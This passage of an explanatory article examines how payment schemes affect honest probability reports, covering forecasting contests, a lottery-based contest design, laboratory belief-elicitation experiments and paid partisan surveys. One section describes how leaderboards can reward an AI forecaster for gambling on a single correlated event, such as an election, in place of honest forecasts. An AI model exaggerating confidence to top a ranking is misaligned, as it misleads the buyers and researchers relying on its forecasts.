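Contest winners have described doing this. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict US college basketball games on Kaggle, a data science competition site. He modeled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which won prizes. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had tried to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each answer as accurate as possible. He estimated that probability by dividing the chance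 that his predictions were right by the number of competitors making similar ones. The same calculation produces the six-to-four split among the ten forecasters.

Rewarding rank makes forecasts less honest and also diverts effort from forecasting. Landgraf had to spend time modelling his rivals, and Witkowski and colleagues object that forecasters who do so have less time to study the events.

The Good Judgment Project also chose its superforecasters by rank, and some of its forecasters seem to have exaggerated their confidence. Moore and colleagues found that 7.8% of forecasts expressed complete certainty, but only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. The certain forecasts were least accurate when people made them soon after a question opened, which the researchers likened to a baseball player "swinging for the fences".

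Ordinary overconfidence could produce the same pattern, and two other findings suggest that gaming was not the main cause. An hour of training in probability roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0, without changing the prize. And if superforecasters had reached the top through lucky gambles, they should have done worse the next year. Mellers and colleagues found no sign that they did, although moving superforecasters into elite teams may have hidden some decline. Forecasters also had to do well over roughly a hundred questions, so one bold guess would not have helped much.

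Exaggeration doesn't always hurt the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others in which a plain average was more accurate with competitive forecasts than with honest ones. The 2013 model assumes that forecasters share some public information and that each also knows something private. An average of honest forecasts gives too much weight to the public information, and competition can correct this by pushing forecasters away from it. But an organiser with honest forecasts can make a similar correction by extremizing them, as the Good Judgment Project did, and will also know what each person thinks.

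### A lottery that makes honesty pay

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a forecasting contest can't give forecasters a strict reason to be honest if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Once the other reports are fixed, a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, but these produce only a finite number of patterns of wins and losses across the possible outcomes. Many reports must therefore give her the same chance of the prize, so she can't always strictly prefer to report what she believes.

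Their solution is to draw the winner by lottery and let accuracy change the odds. They call it the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. For one event and *n* forecasters, it gives forecaster *i* this chance of winning:

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (*R*ᵢ − the average *R* of the other forecasters)

Here *R* is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, such as 1 minus the Brier score. Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls according to how their score compares with the others'. No chance can fall below zero, because nobody can trail the others by more than 1, and the chances always add up to 1.

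A forecaster's report affects only her own score, so the only part of the formula she controls is *R*ᵢ divided by *n*. She maximises her chance of winning by maximising her expected score, which means reporting her true belief. This holds whatever the others report, even if she thinks they know more than she does. In the example with ten forecasters, the one who says 100% now has an 11.6% chance of winning if the event happens and a 3.6% chance if it doesn't. Her overall chance is 8.4%, compared with 10% if she says 60%.

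Subtracting the others' average from each person's score avoids an incentive to misreport. If each person's chance of winning were instead their score divided by the total, a forecaster would do better by shifting her report towards the less likely outcome, because the total depends on whether the event happens.

ELF needs a score with upper and lower limits, which rules out the log score, because an infinite loss can't be turned into a probability of winning. It also assumes that forecasters want only to win. Their attitude to risk doesn't matter, because there is only one prize and they always prefer a higher chance of winning it. With several events, the organiser averages each person's chances across them, and forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, even if the events are closely connected.

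The drawback is that luck mostly determines who wins the prize. Under the formula, nobody's chance can exceed 2/*n*, so the best of 1,000 forecasters has at most a 1 in 500 chance of winning. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other truthful contest picks the better forecaster more often.

With many events, their second design does better in principle. It holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%. Forecasters still do best by being honest, as long as news about one event would not change their beliefs about the other events or about how rivals will do on those events.

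However, the number of events needed to identify the best forecaster can be very large. Suppose the best of ten forecasters has an average Brier score of 0.15 and the rest have 0.20, about the gap between superforecasters and trained ordinary teams midway through the time a question is open. She would win 10.5% of the lotteries and each rival would win 9.9%. Her expected lead over any one rival would reach two standard errors only after about 26,000 events, and a Good Judgment Project season had around a hundred. An organiser who wants to find the best forecaster in a single season would probably still choose the ordinary ranking and accept some exaggeration in the forecasts.

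### Leaderboards for AI forecasters

Developers of AI forecasting systems compete on leaderboards too, and buyers and researchers are likely to choose the systems at the top. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that these rankings reward gambling, especially when the answers to many questions depend on one event.

Their example is a system that has to forecast American politics and economics in 2025 from September 2024. One question might be whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. The answers to this and many other questions depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster estimates the probability of an event under each possible winner, then averages the two, weighted by each candidate's chances. A forecaster that wants to come first should pick a winner and answer every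 question as if that result were certain. If the guess is right, its answers will be better than the honest forecaster's across the whole set.

Paleka and colleagues show the effect with coins. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin to decide whether a second coin will land heads two thirds or one third of the time, then tosses the second coin many times. Three forecasters predict each toss in advance, and the best total log score wins. The table gives their expected scores per toss, where closer to zero is better.

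| Forecast for heads | If the coin favours heads | If the coin favours tails | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/2 (the honest forecast) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never wins a long contest, because one of the gamblers will have guessed the coin correctly. Every toss depends on the same hidden coin, so adding tosses makes it more certain that the lucky gambler will finish first. If the questions were independent, adding more would instead give reckless forecasters more chances to be wrong.

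This can happen even if no developer or model intends it. If a hundred systems lean in different directions on an election, the ones that happened to lean towards the actual result will rank highest, and their scores will overstate how well they are likely to do next time.

Nobody seems to have caught an AI forecaster exploiting the flaw on purpose. Paleka and colleagues cite the human contest winner from 2022 but no AI example, and they wrote in 2025 that it "remains unclear" whether language models do it. They doubted it partly because the gamble works only if a system assumes the same election result in every answer, and models at the time often gave inconsistent probabilities on related questions. This inconsistency is a weak safeguard, since more capable models may be more consistent, and a developer could tell a system which result to assume.

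ELF would remove the reason to gamble even on connected questions, but luck would mostly decide the winner, so the result would be of little use to someone choosing a system. The version with separate lotteries requires the questions to be independent, and here they are not. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest can reliably find the best forecaster for every possible set of questions, however large. For example, a thousand questions that all have the same answer for the same reason provide no more evidence than one.

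Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing systems over several separate periods and reporting how much their results vary, as investors do when they compare a fund's returns with its risk. Both the forecast date and the date the questions close have to change, or the same undecided election could determine the ranking every time. It would still be hard to isolate the effect of a shock as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, which can affect almost every question about the following years.

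## A laboratory test in which explaining the payment made reports less truthful

Researchers who study markets and tournaments can see what forecasters report but not what they believe. Laboratory experimenters can avoid this problem by telling participants the probability of an event and then asking them to report it. A participant who understands the question and gives a different number has made a false report. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) used this method to test a payment scheme that many economists considered the best available. Participants who were shown exactly how the scheme paid made nearly twice as many false reports as participants who were told only that accuracy paid best.

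### A score that sets the chance of a prize

Paying people by their Brier score gives those who dislike risk a reason to move their reports towards 50%. In 2013, the economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed a remedy called the binarized scoring rule. The forecaster wins either a fixed prize or nothing, and the score sets her chance of winning.

In the version that Danz and colleagues used, the prize was $8, and a participant reported the probability that a hidden urn was red. The computer then drew two random numbers between 0 and 100. She won if the urn was red and her report was above the smaller number, or if the urn was blue and her report was below the larger one.

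Suppose she reports 80%. If the urn is red, she loses only if both numbers are above 80, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If it is blue, she loses only if both are below 80, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. In each case, her chance of losing equals the Brier score of her report. The Brier score is strictly proper, so she has the best overall chance of winning if she reports what she believes.

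In theory, her attitude to risk doesn't matter because there is only one prize to win, as in Witkowski and colleagues' lottery contest. This table gives her chances of winning if the urn has an 80% chance of being red.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
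| 80% (the truth) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers her overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, which costs her eight cents on average. In the two middle columns, the false report looks much better than that, because it lowers her chance by five points if the urn is red and raises it by fifteen if the urn is blue. To see that this is a bad trade, she has to remember that red is four times as likely as blue.

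Hossain and Okui had earlier found that the rule worked better than paying money in proportion to the score. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, ran nearly the same experiment but gave each participant only one of the two rules, and the results held. Many people could still misreport under the rule, even if it works better than the one before it.

### What participants did when they saw the numbers

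Danz and colleagues recruited 299 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh and divided them among five versions of one task. In each of ten rounds, participants learned the chance (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) that the hidden urn was red and reported it. They then saw two balls drawn from the urn, one at a time, and revised their answer after each. The main analysis used only the first report in each round, when the correct answer was on the screen.

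The researchers offered everyone the same $8 prizes and told them that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payment. The full-information group read how the random draws worked, saw the chance of winning under each urn change as they moved a slider, and saw the chance they had earned after each round. A second group also had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, as in the last column of the table above. A third group read a description of the draws but saw no figures, and a fourth received only the information given to everyone.

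The next table shows how often each group's reports were false. The last three columns exclude rounds in which the true chance was 50%.

| What participants saw | People | False reports, all rounds | False reports, true chance not 50% | Shaded towards 50% | Too extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment information | 60 | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Full information and a calculator | 59 | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
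| Description without figures | 60 | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Assurance only | 60 | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

(The remaining false reports were on the wrong side of 50%.)

Only 15% of the people with full information reported the true chance in every round, compared with 50% of those with the assurance alone. The false reports missed by 17 percentage points on average, too much for most of them to be slips of the slider. Some participants misreported knowingly. One explained that an even answer would win the $8 "75 percent of the time regardless of which urn was selected". When asked afterwards, 70% of the full-information group said they had always given their most accurate guess, compared with 85% of the assurance group.

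The working paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), gave slightly different figures for the assurance group. In that version, 20.6% of all reports were false, as were 22.5% of reports made when the true chance was not 50%. The full-information figures of 41.5% and 52.8% were the same in both versions.

Within the full-information group, more false reports moved towards 50% than towards the nearer extreme, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). The comparison between groups is stronger evidence of a pull towards 50%. Full information made shading towards 50% about five times as common (p < 0.001), whereas its effect on reports that were too extreme could easily be due to chance.

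A fifth group of 60 people began with only the assurance, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned. The share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two (p = 0.003), which confirms that people misreported more as they learned how the payment worked. The group's results don't support the pull towards 50%, though, because in the last two rounds, when the true chance was not 50%, 27.5% of reports were too extreme and only 8.7% were too close to 50%. One participant in the study admitted sometimes reporting 100% because "I wasn't going to lose my own money".

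### Mistake or preference

Danz and colleagues roughly estimated why people in the full-information group misreported when the true chance was not 50%. About 38% of the false reports seemed to come from the task itself, since that many occurred even when people knew nothing about the figures. Another 25% disappeared when people had the calculator, so those participants had probably failed to combine the two chances correctly. The other 37% came from something else about the payment.

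Some people may dislike having a poor chance of winning in either case, and give up a little of their overall chance to avoid it. This differs from ordinary risk aversion, which the rule is designed to make irrelevant. The researchers also measured each person's willingness to take risks, which did not predict who misreported.

To test the payments alone, the researchers showed 162 other people eleven pairs of chances of winning, like those in the first table, and did not ask them what they believed. Each person chose a pair twice, once knowing that the first chance in the pair would count with a probability of 20%, and once knowing that it would count with a probability of 30%. When the probability was 20%, at most 30% of people chose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, while 50.6% chose a pair that was too even and 19.8% chose one that was too lopsided. When it was 30%,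 at most 43% chose the best pair, while 38.3% chose one that was too even and 18.5% chose one that was too lopsided.

People in this test chose a bet and made no statement about the world, so they could not lie. Most chose a bet that they should have rejected under the theory. Many participants in the main experiment may have treated the slider the same way, picking a payment they liked, and the probability attached to it went into the data as their belief. Their reports were false, but they may not have intended to deceive anyone. People in the choice test also had less help, since nobody had told them how to get the best chance of winning.

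### Beliefs that nobody supplied

Experimenters rarely tell people a probability and then need to ask them for it, so Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known 2007 study by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund, in which men were more confident than women about how well they had done at adding numbers. They analysed answers from 142 students, who reported their chances of having come first, second, third or fourth in a group of four. Among students who saw no figures for the payment, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with the same scores did, but the gap was only 4 points, and could easily be due to chance, among those who saw the figures.

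A researcher who saw only the second set of answers might have concluded that men and women were equally confident. But the two gaps differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. It matters mainly because it agrees with the much clearer result from the urns.

Explaining the payment also made reports less truthful under the older rule, which pays money in proportion to the Brier score, so the problem is not limited to prize lotteries. In two online groups of 60, when the true chance was not 50%, 39.2% of reports were false with payment information and 25.6% without it.

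*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyses the original data and confirms the bias towards 50%, which holds under a range of statistical checks. The reanalysis makes a calculation error less likely, but it can't show that other people would behave the same way.

### Paid answers against unpaid ones

Everyone in the urn experiment could win money, so the results show only the effect of explaining the payment. Testing the effect of offering it would require comparing paid answers with unpaid ones.

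Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, did this with online participants and questions that had known correct answers. One group answered under the binarized rule, and another said what they thought with no reward for accuracy. A third group used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, in which a participant states a probability and the computer draws a random one. If the computer's number is higher, she gets a lottery ticket with that chance of winning the prize. Otherwise, she wins the prize if the event happens. Someone who overstates the event's chance may miss a better ticket, and someone who understates it may get a ticket that is less likely to win than the event is to happen, so honesty is again the best strategy.

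People in the binarized group made larger errors than people who earned nothing for accuracy. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak group also did worse than the unpaid group, but by less. Both paid methods took more time and effort. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research network that published the paper, people who were good with numbers made fewer errors under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method but not under the binarized rule. This fits the urn results, where a quarter of the false reports apparently came from difficulty with the calculation but more than a third did not.

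Danz and colleagues also cite several comparisons in which paid answers were better than unpaid ones. But Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), who reviewed the methods that experimenters use, concluded that complex payment schemes do not systematically beat simply asking people, and they generally prefer simpler rewards. Niederle and Vesterlund's original study used a simple reward, paying participants $1 for correctly guessing their rank. A participant who wants the dollar does best to name the rank she thinks most likely. Her guess tells the experimenter less than a full set of probabilities would, because she could name the same rank whether she thought it 40% or 90% likely.

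The Pittsburgh results support a simple approach for experimenters who need exact probabilities: offer the prize, truthfully assure people that accuracy pays, and leave out the figures. Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with this advice because people who don't know how the rule works can't be responding to its details. They are trusting the experimenter or doing what the experimenter asked. Only one of the 60 people in the assurance group accepted the offer to see the exact payment rule at the end.

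### When the forecaster has money riding on the event

Participants in the urn experiment had no stake in which urn it was. A bank economist forecasting a recession or a farmer forecasting a drought does have a stake in the outcome, which gives them a reason to misreport even if they understand the payment perfectly.

Suppose a forecaster believes that her firm has a 70% chance of winning a contract. She will receive a $100 bonus if it wins, and she also earns $100 minus $100 times her Brier score for her forecast. If she cares only about her average income, she should report 70% with or without the bonus. But if she is risk-averse and values money by its square root, her best report is about 65% without the bonus, as before, and about 58% with it.

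By reporting 58% instead of 70%, she earns about $9 less for the forecast if the firm wins the contract and $15 more if it loses. Her average income falls by $1.44, but she gets more money when she has no bonus, so the forecast works as insurance. With a $1,000 bonus and the same payment for accuracy, she would report about 40%, and anyone who believed her would think the firm was likely to lose.

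Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, proved that risk-averse forecasters lower their reports in this way under every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events. The bias from hedging need not flatter the forecaster. Someone whose bonus depends on success will sound pessimistic about it, whereas someone trying to impress investors would sound optimistic. An outsider who doesn't know which motive is stronger can't tell in which direction to correct the forecast.

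Paying with a chance of a prize doesn't solve this problem either, because the prize is worth more to her if she has missed the bonus. Armantier and Treich point out that the method works in theory only if the bonus is also paid in chances of winning the prize. An experimenter can arrange this, but a client usually can't change how an adviser's salary or investments depend on the event.

In their journal article *Eliciting beliefs* (2013), Armantier and Treich tested the theory in Burkina Faso with 301 current and former university students, in seven groups. The students forecast the results of rolling two ten-sided dice, so the researchers again knew the correct probabilities. They paid the students in proportion to a Brier-type score, up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. Two groups also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event they were forecasting happened.

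Students with a bonus generally gave lower probabilities for the more likely events, and those with the larger bonus gave the lowest. The effect was smaller than the theory predicted. With the larger bonus, a risk-averse person should understate the chance of every event, but students still overstated the least likely ones.

Another two groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event as well as forecast it. They tended to bet heavily on likely events while reporting lower probabilities for them than students who couldn't bet, so their forecasts alone would have made them seem less confident. In the theoretical model, a forecaster who can also bet may give the same report for a range of beliefs and adjust only the size of the bet. The students' reports varied less than usual near the middle of the scale but did not become constant.

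### Higher pay and harder questions

Danz and colleagues offered $8 for copying a number from the screen. A defender of payment could reply that too little money depended on the answer to make anyone give up a comfortable one, and that people need no encouragement to answer such an easy question. On this view, payment should help most when the sums are large and the questions are hard.

The experiment in Burkina Faso tested larger sums. One group could earn up to 40,000 francs for a forecast, slightly more than the average monthly starting salary of a university graduate. Their reports were more biased towards 50% than those of students who could earn a tenth as much. Armantier and Treich attribute this to people becoming more cautious, relative to the amount at risk, as that amount grows. If so, raising the payment strengthens the incentive to even out the possible returns more than the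 incentive to report accurately. The binarized rule should prevent this if people behave as the theory assumes, but neither study tested it with a month's salary.

The same experiment varied the difficulty of the questions. In the easiest set, the dice gave a number from 1 to 100 and students judged the chance that it would fall in a certain range. In the hardest set, they judged the chance of different totals of the two dice. At ordinary pay, the questions about totals produced the most biased reports and the most errors in ranking events by likelihood. At ten times the pay, the gap between easy and hard questions was smaller, but the totals still produced the most of both. Students did not learn how to work out the probabilities just because they could earn a month's salary. The gap may have narrowed partly because the high pay increased the bias on easy questions.

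In a harder part of the urn experiment, participants had to revise their estimates after seeing the balls. Excluding cases where the balls made the answer certain, only 6.9% of these answers were exactly right. Among people with full payment information, 33% of answers were more than 15 percentage points from the correct one, compared with 25% to 28% in most other groups. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, people with full information answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for people with only the assurance. Explaining the payment therefore did not improve answers to the harder questions, although its effect was smaller than on the easier ones.

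There is some evidence that payment makes people think. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), an earlier comparison by Burdea and Woon, found that less-educated participants were more accurate under complex payment schemes than for a flat fee. The flat fee also produced the most answers of exactly 50% on some questions about beliefs that the experimenters had not supplied. The reverse happened in Pittsburgh, perhaps because participants on a flat fee can choose 50% to avoid thinking about the question, while those whose pay depends on their answers can choose it after thinking carefully about the prize.

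All these tasks were short, and participants could improve their answers only by thinking harder. A forecaster asked about next year's inflation can also read reports, build a model or call someone who knows more. The laboratory results therefore give little reason to doubt that payment can get forecasters to do more research, though they suggest that it may be a poor way to get them to report honestly.

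Armantier and Treich also found a possible use for unpaid answers. They gave one group of students a flat fee and asked them to imagine the highest payments. This group's reports were less biased than those of the ordinary paid group but noisier. Which kind of answer is better depends on how many people the researcher can ask. Suppose paid answers are on average 10 points too close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, while unpaid answers are on average 5 points too close, with a standard deviation of 20. A single paid answer is then more accurate, with an expected squared error of 200 against 425. But averaging reduces the random errors and not the shared bias, so if people's errors are independent, the average of more than four unpaid answers is more accurate than the average of the same number of paid ones.

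## Paying partisans for correct answers

Apart from the money, the students in these experiments had no reason to care whether an urn was red or blue, but supporters of a political party often care what the answer to a question is. In 1988, near the end of Republican Ronald Reagan's presidency, an election survey asked Americans how unemployment compared with 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. More than 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had got better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did.

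Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, consider two explanations for such gaps. Some Democrats may have known that unemployment had fallen but denied it to avoid giving Reagan the credit, which political scientists call cheerleading. Or they may have believed it hadn't fallen.

Paying for correct answers should help separate these explanations. A cheerleader loses money each time she gives an answer she knows is wrong, so payment should narrow the gap between the parties and make people more accurate. Someone who believes a wrong answer expects to be paid for it, so payment should not change her answer.

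### Small payments with large effects

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues ran two experiments on paying partisans for correct answers, reported in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). They asked Americans about the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the average Republican answer with the average Democratic one. Bullock later summarised the results with Lenz in a review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019).

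In the 2008 experiment, some people received a lottery entry for each correct answer, worth about 17 cents on average. The gap between the parties' answers was 12% of the scale without payment and 5% with it. In 2012, the researchers paid between 10 cents and $1 per correct answer, and the gap fell from 15% to 6% of the scale. At $1 per correct answer, the gap shrank by 80%.

The researchers also paid some people a smaller amount for answering "don't know". If a correct answer earns 50 cents and "don't know" earns 10, anyone with more than a 20% chance of being right earns more on average by guessing, so only people with almost no idea should choose "don't know". People chose it for 15% of their answers when it earned nothing and 46% when it paid, although some may have preferred a certain payment to a gamble. One combination of payments eliminated the partisan gap.

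Many of the unpaid answers therefore seem to have come from people who had no real belief to report or hide. They had to give an answer, and their party's side was an easy choice. This is less dishonest than denying a known fact, but a reader of the survey would still mistake these guesses for convictions.

Prior and colleagues found a similar effect in two national samples, of 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each person answered five questions on subjects such as unemployment, the federal debt and the price of petrol, with a time limit to discourage them from looking up the answers. Among unpaid partisans, errors that favoured their own party were 11.5 percentage points more common than errors that did the opposite. Among those paid $1 or $2 per correct answer, the gap was 6.1 points. The margin of error on this 5.4-point reduction is about five points either way, so the true reduction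 could be anywhere from close to zero to about 10 points.

In 2008, a third group received no money, only a message in red that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could.

| Partisans in 2008 | Errors flattering their party | Correct answers | Errors against their party |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or message | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% |
| Message asking for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% |
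| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% |

The message reduced partisan bias about as much as the money did, but it hardly changed the share of correct answers. People mostly replaced errors that helped their party with errors that hurt it. They may have suspected themselves of bias and overcorrected. Bullock and Lenz add that other researchers found no clear effect from brief appeals.

Payments and appeals affected only people who knew a fair amount about politics. Well-informed partisans gave the most biased answers without payments or appeals, but not with them. That fits cheerleading, since people can only hide an answer they know. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people who know little about the economy can't work out the federal debt in 45 seconds, even when offered $2.

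### Lying, guessing and thinking harder

Payment can also narrow the gap by making people think harder, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that they had been lying. Bullock and Lenz describe a Republican who isn't sure what happened to unemployment under Barack Obama. She may remember only the bad economic news from those years, or assume that things generally go badly under Democrats. If a dollar depends on her answer, she may search her memory more evenly. Her unpaid answer was sincere but lazy, and the payment made her try harder without making her more honest. Bullock and Lenz conclude that the payment experiments can't separate greater effort from greater honesty.

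Stronger evidence of deliberate false answers comes from a study that didn't rely on memory. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabeled photographs of the crowds at Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which photograph had more people. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the wrong one, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton voters. It is hard to see how someone could sincerely get this wrong, and the difference suggests that about one Trump voter in eight was cheerleading.

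Most false answers to other questions may still be sincere. The political scientist Adam Berinsky gave people a list of statements and asked only how many they believed, so nobody had to admit to believing any particular one. Half the lists included the false claim that Obama is a Muslim. By comparing the average counts for the two kinds of list, Berinsky estimated that 37% of Republicans believed the claim, while 44% agreed with it when he asked them directly. If the method worked, about 7% of Republicans agreed with the claim only to support their party, and the rest of those who agreed believed it.

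### Gaps that payment left standing

Peterson and Iyengar (2021) paid people for correct answers about more heated disputes in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, including climate change, voter fraud in the 2016 election and Trump's claim that Obama had wiretapped him. People could also look for information before answering. *When Talk Isn’t Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026) reports that the payments reduced the gap between the parties by one third. Peterson acknowledged in an interview for Dolan's (2020) *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* that higher stakes for being wrong might have reduced the gap further.

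Peterson and Iyengar's follow-up on COVID-19, *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, found even less cheerleading. In July 2020, 1,447 partisans chose a news report from one of five sources, read it and then answered a factual question. Without payment, the parties differed by an average of 29 percentage points in how often they answered the COVID-19 questions correctly. Paying 25 cents per correct answer raised the share of correct answers by one point, and paying $1 raised it by three. Even if the three-point rise had come entirely from the party that disliked the correct answer, the gap would have narrowed by only about six points.

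The payments didn't change which news people chose to read either. Republicans were 34 points more likely than Democrats to choose a right-leaning outlet, even though partisan reports sometimes left out the fact needed to answer the question. This suggests that people trusted the outlets they chose, since the payments gave them a reason to avoid any they privately distrusted.

In *Polarization and public health*, Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of payment on a forecast. In early April 2020, they asked 2,000 Americans how many new COVID-19 cases the United States would confirm that month. They told 1,013 of the respondents that ten people, drawn at random, would each receive $100 minus $1 for every percentage point of error in their prediction. Strong Democrats predicted 231,129 cases on average, and strong Republicans predicted 174,491. The actual number was 901,670.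 The gap between the parties was slightly larger among people who could win money, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The incentive was small, but not unusually so. A Republican who was sure there would be 231,000 cases but said 174,000 would have given up only 24 cents on average, because the chance of being drawn was about 1%. That is still more than a lottery entry was worth in the 2008 experiment. Payment did significantly reduce the gap on an openly political question in the same survey. This makes it more likely that people believed their COVID-19 forecasts, which is how Allcott and colleagues interpret the result.

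But the forecasts varied so widely that the test was weak. By a rough calculation from their spread, the margin of error on any change in the gap was about 55,000 cases, nearly as large as the gap itself. Payment could have removed much of the partisan difference without the researchers being able to detect it.

The payment rule also favoured low predictions. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 cases are equally likely. If she predicts 200,000, she will be wrong by 100%, 0% or 50%, for an average error of 50%. If she predicts 100,000, her average error is 42%. The rule therefore gave even a forecaster who cared only about money a reason to report less than her middle estimate. Because this was true for members of both parties, it can't explain why they disagreed.

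People's behavior is better evidence that they were sincere. Allcott and colleagues used smartphone location data to count visits to shops, restaurants and other public places. In the week of 6 April, visits were 11.5% higher in strongly Republican counties than in strongly Democratic ones, after adjusting for local policies, infections, incomes and other differences. Few people would risk catching a dangerous disease just to support their party in a survey, though some of these visits may reflect jobs or habits that the adjustments missed.

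Investors also act on partisan views even when it costs them money. Bullock and Lenz cite a study of mutual-fund managers who shifted about 7% of assets into companies run by people from their own party. Their funds earned lower returns and carried more risk as a result. If these managers were biased but sincere, paying them for accuracy wouldn't have made them more honest.

### Answers that the examiner will mark correct

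Paying for correct answers also raises the question of who decides what is correct. A Republican who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures might still give the official number to earn a dollar. The gap between the parties would shrink, but her paid answer would be less honest than her unpaid one. (Developers face a similar problem when they reward an AI model according to a judge's verdict.)

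Bullock and Lenz discuss one version of this objection, that people assume university researchers want liberal answers. If so, payment should have the largest effect on questions whose correct answers favour Democrats. But Bullock and colleagues found a larger effect when the correct answers favoured Republicans, and Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood found something similar in 2018. It is therefore unlikely that people simply gave liberal answers to get paid.

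However, this test can't detect people who expect the researcher to use official statistics. They would move towards the official figure whichever party it favoured, and whether or not they believed it.

Berinsky tested more directly whether people would give a particular answer for a reward. He let some people finish the survey five minutes early if they rejected the rumour that Obama was a Muslim. Among Republicans, 42% of those offered this incentive still said he was, compared with 44% of those not offered it. Hardly anyone seems to have changed their answer to save time, but people might value five minutes less than a dollar.

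The problem is harder to avoid when experts still disagree or may change their minds. One COVID-19 question in Peterson and Iyengar's follow-up asked whether the virus was man-made in a Chinese laboratory. They marked "no" as correct, noting that this was the scientific consensus at the time. Anyone who disagreed with the consensus could earn the money only by giving an answer they thought was false. Few people seem to have done this, since payment barely increased correct answers on COVID-19 overall.

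### Inflation forecasts before and after an election

Forecasts avoid part of this problem because the researcher doesn't know the answer yet either. Rholes and Wabitsch asked Americans to predict inflation over the next year, in September 2024 under a Democratic president and in March 2025 under a Republican one. They collected 2,017 responses, about half in each round. Everyone received $2 immediately and another payment a year later. Some received a fixed $4 for the later payment, and others received up to $10, depending on how close their prediction came to the official inflation rate.

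| Predicted inflation | Democrats, fixed fee | Democrats, paid for accuracy | Republicans, fixed fee | Republicans, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, average | 2.1% | 0.2% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| September 2024, median | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| March 2025, average | 14.9% | 6.3% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| March 2025, median | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

When paid a fixed fee, supporters of whichever party was out of power predicted much higher inflation than supporters of the governing party. Paying for accuracy affected their forecasts most, and the stronger response switched parties when the presidency changed hands. To compare all the forecasts and not just the averages, Rholes and Wabitsch calculated how far one party's forecasts would have to move to match the other's. Paying for accuracy reduced this distance by 75% in the first round and 66% in the second. They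 conclude that most of the disagreement was "cheap talk", meaning statements people make because they lose nothing by making them.

The effect looks smaller in the medians. In March 2025, payment reduced the gap between the two averages from 16.5 percentage points to 6.9, but the gap between the medians only fell from 3.2 points to 2.0. Much of the change came from fewer people giving extreme forecasts. Carelessness alone can't explain those forecasts, because random mistakes wouldn't shift from one party to the other when the presidency changed hands. But a Democrat who felt gloomy about the economy might have been sincere both when she typed a huge number without much thought and when, with money at stake, she was more careful or looked up a professional forecast.

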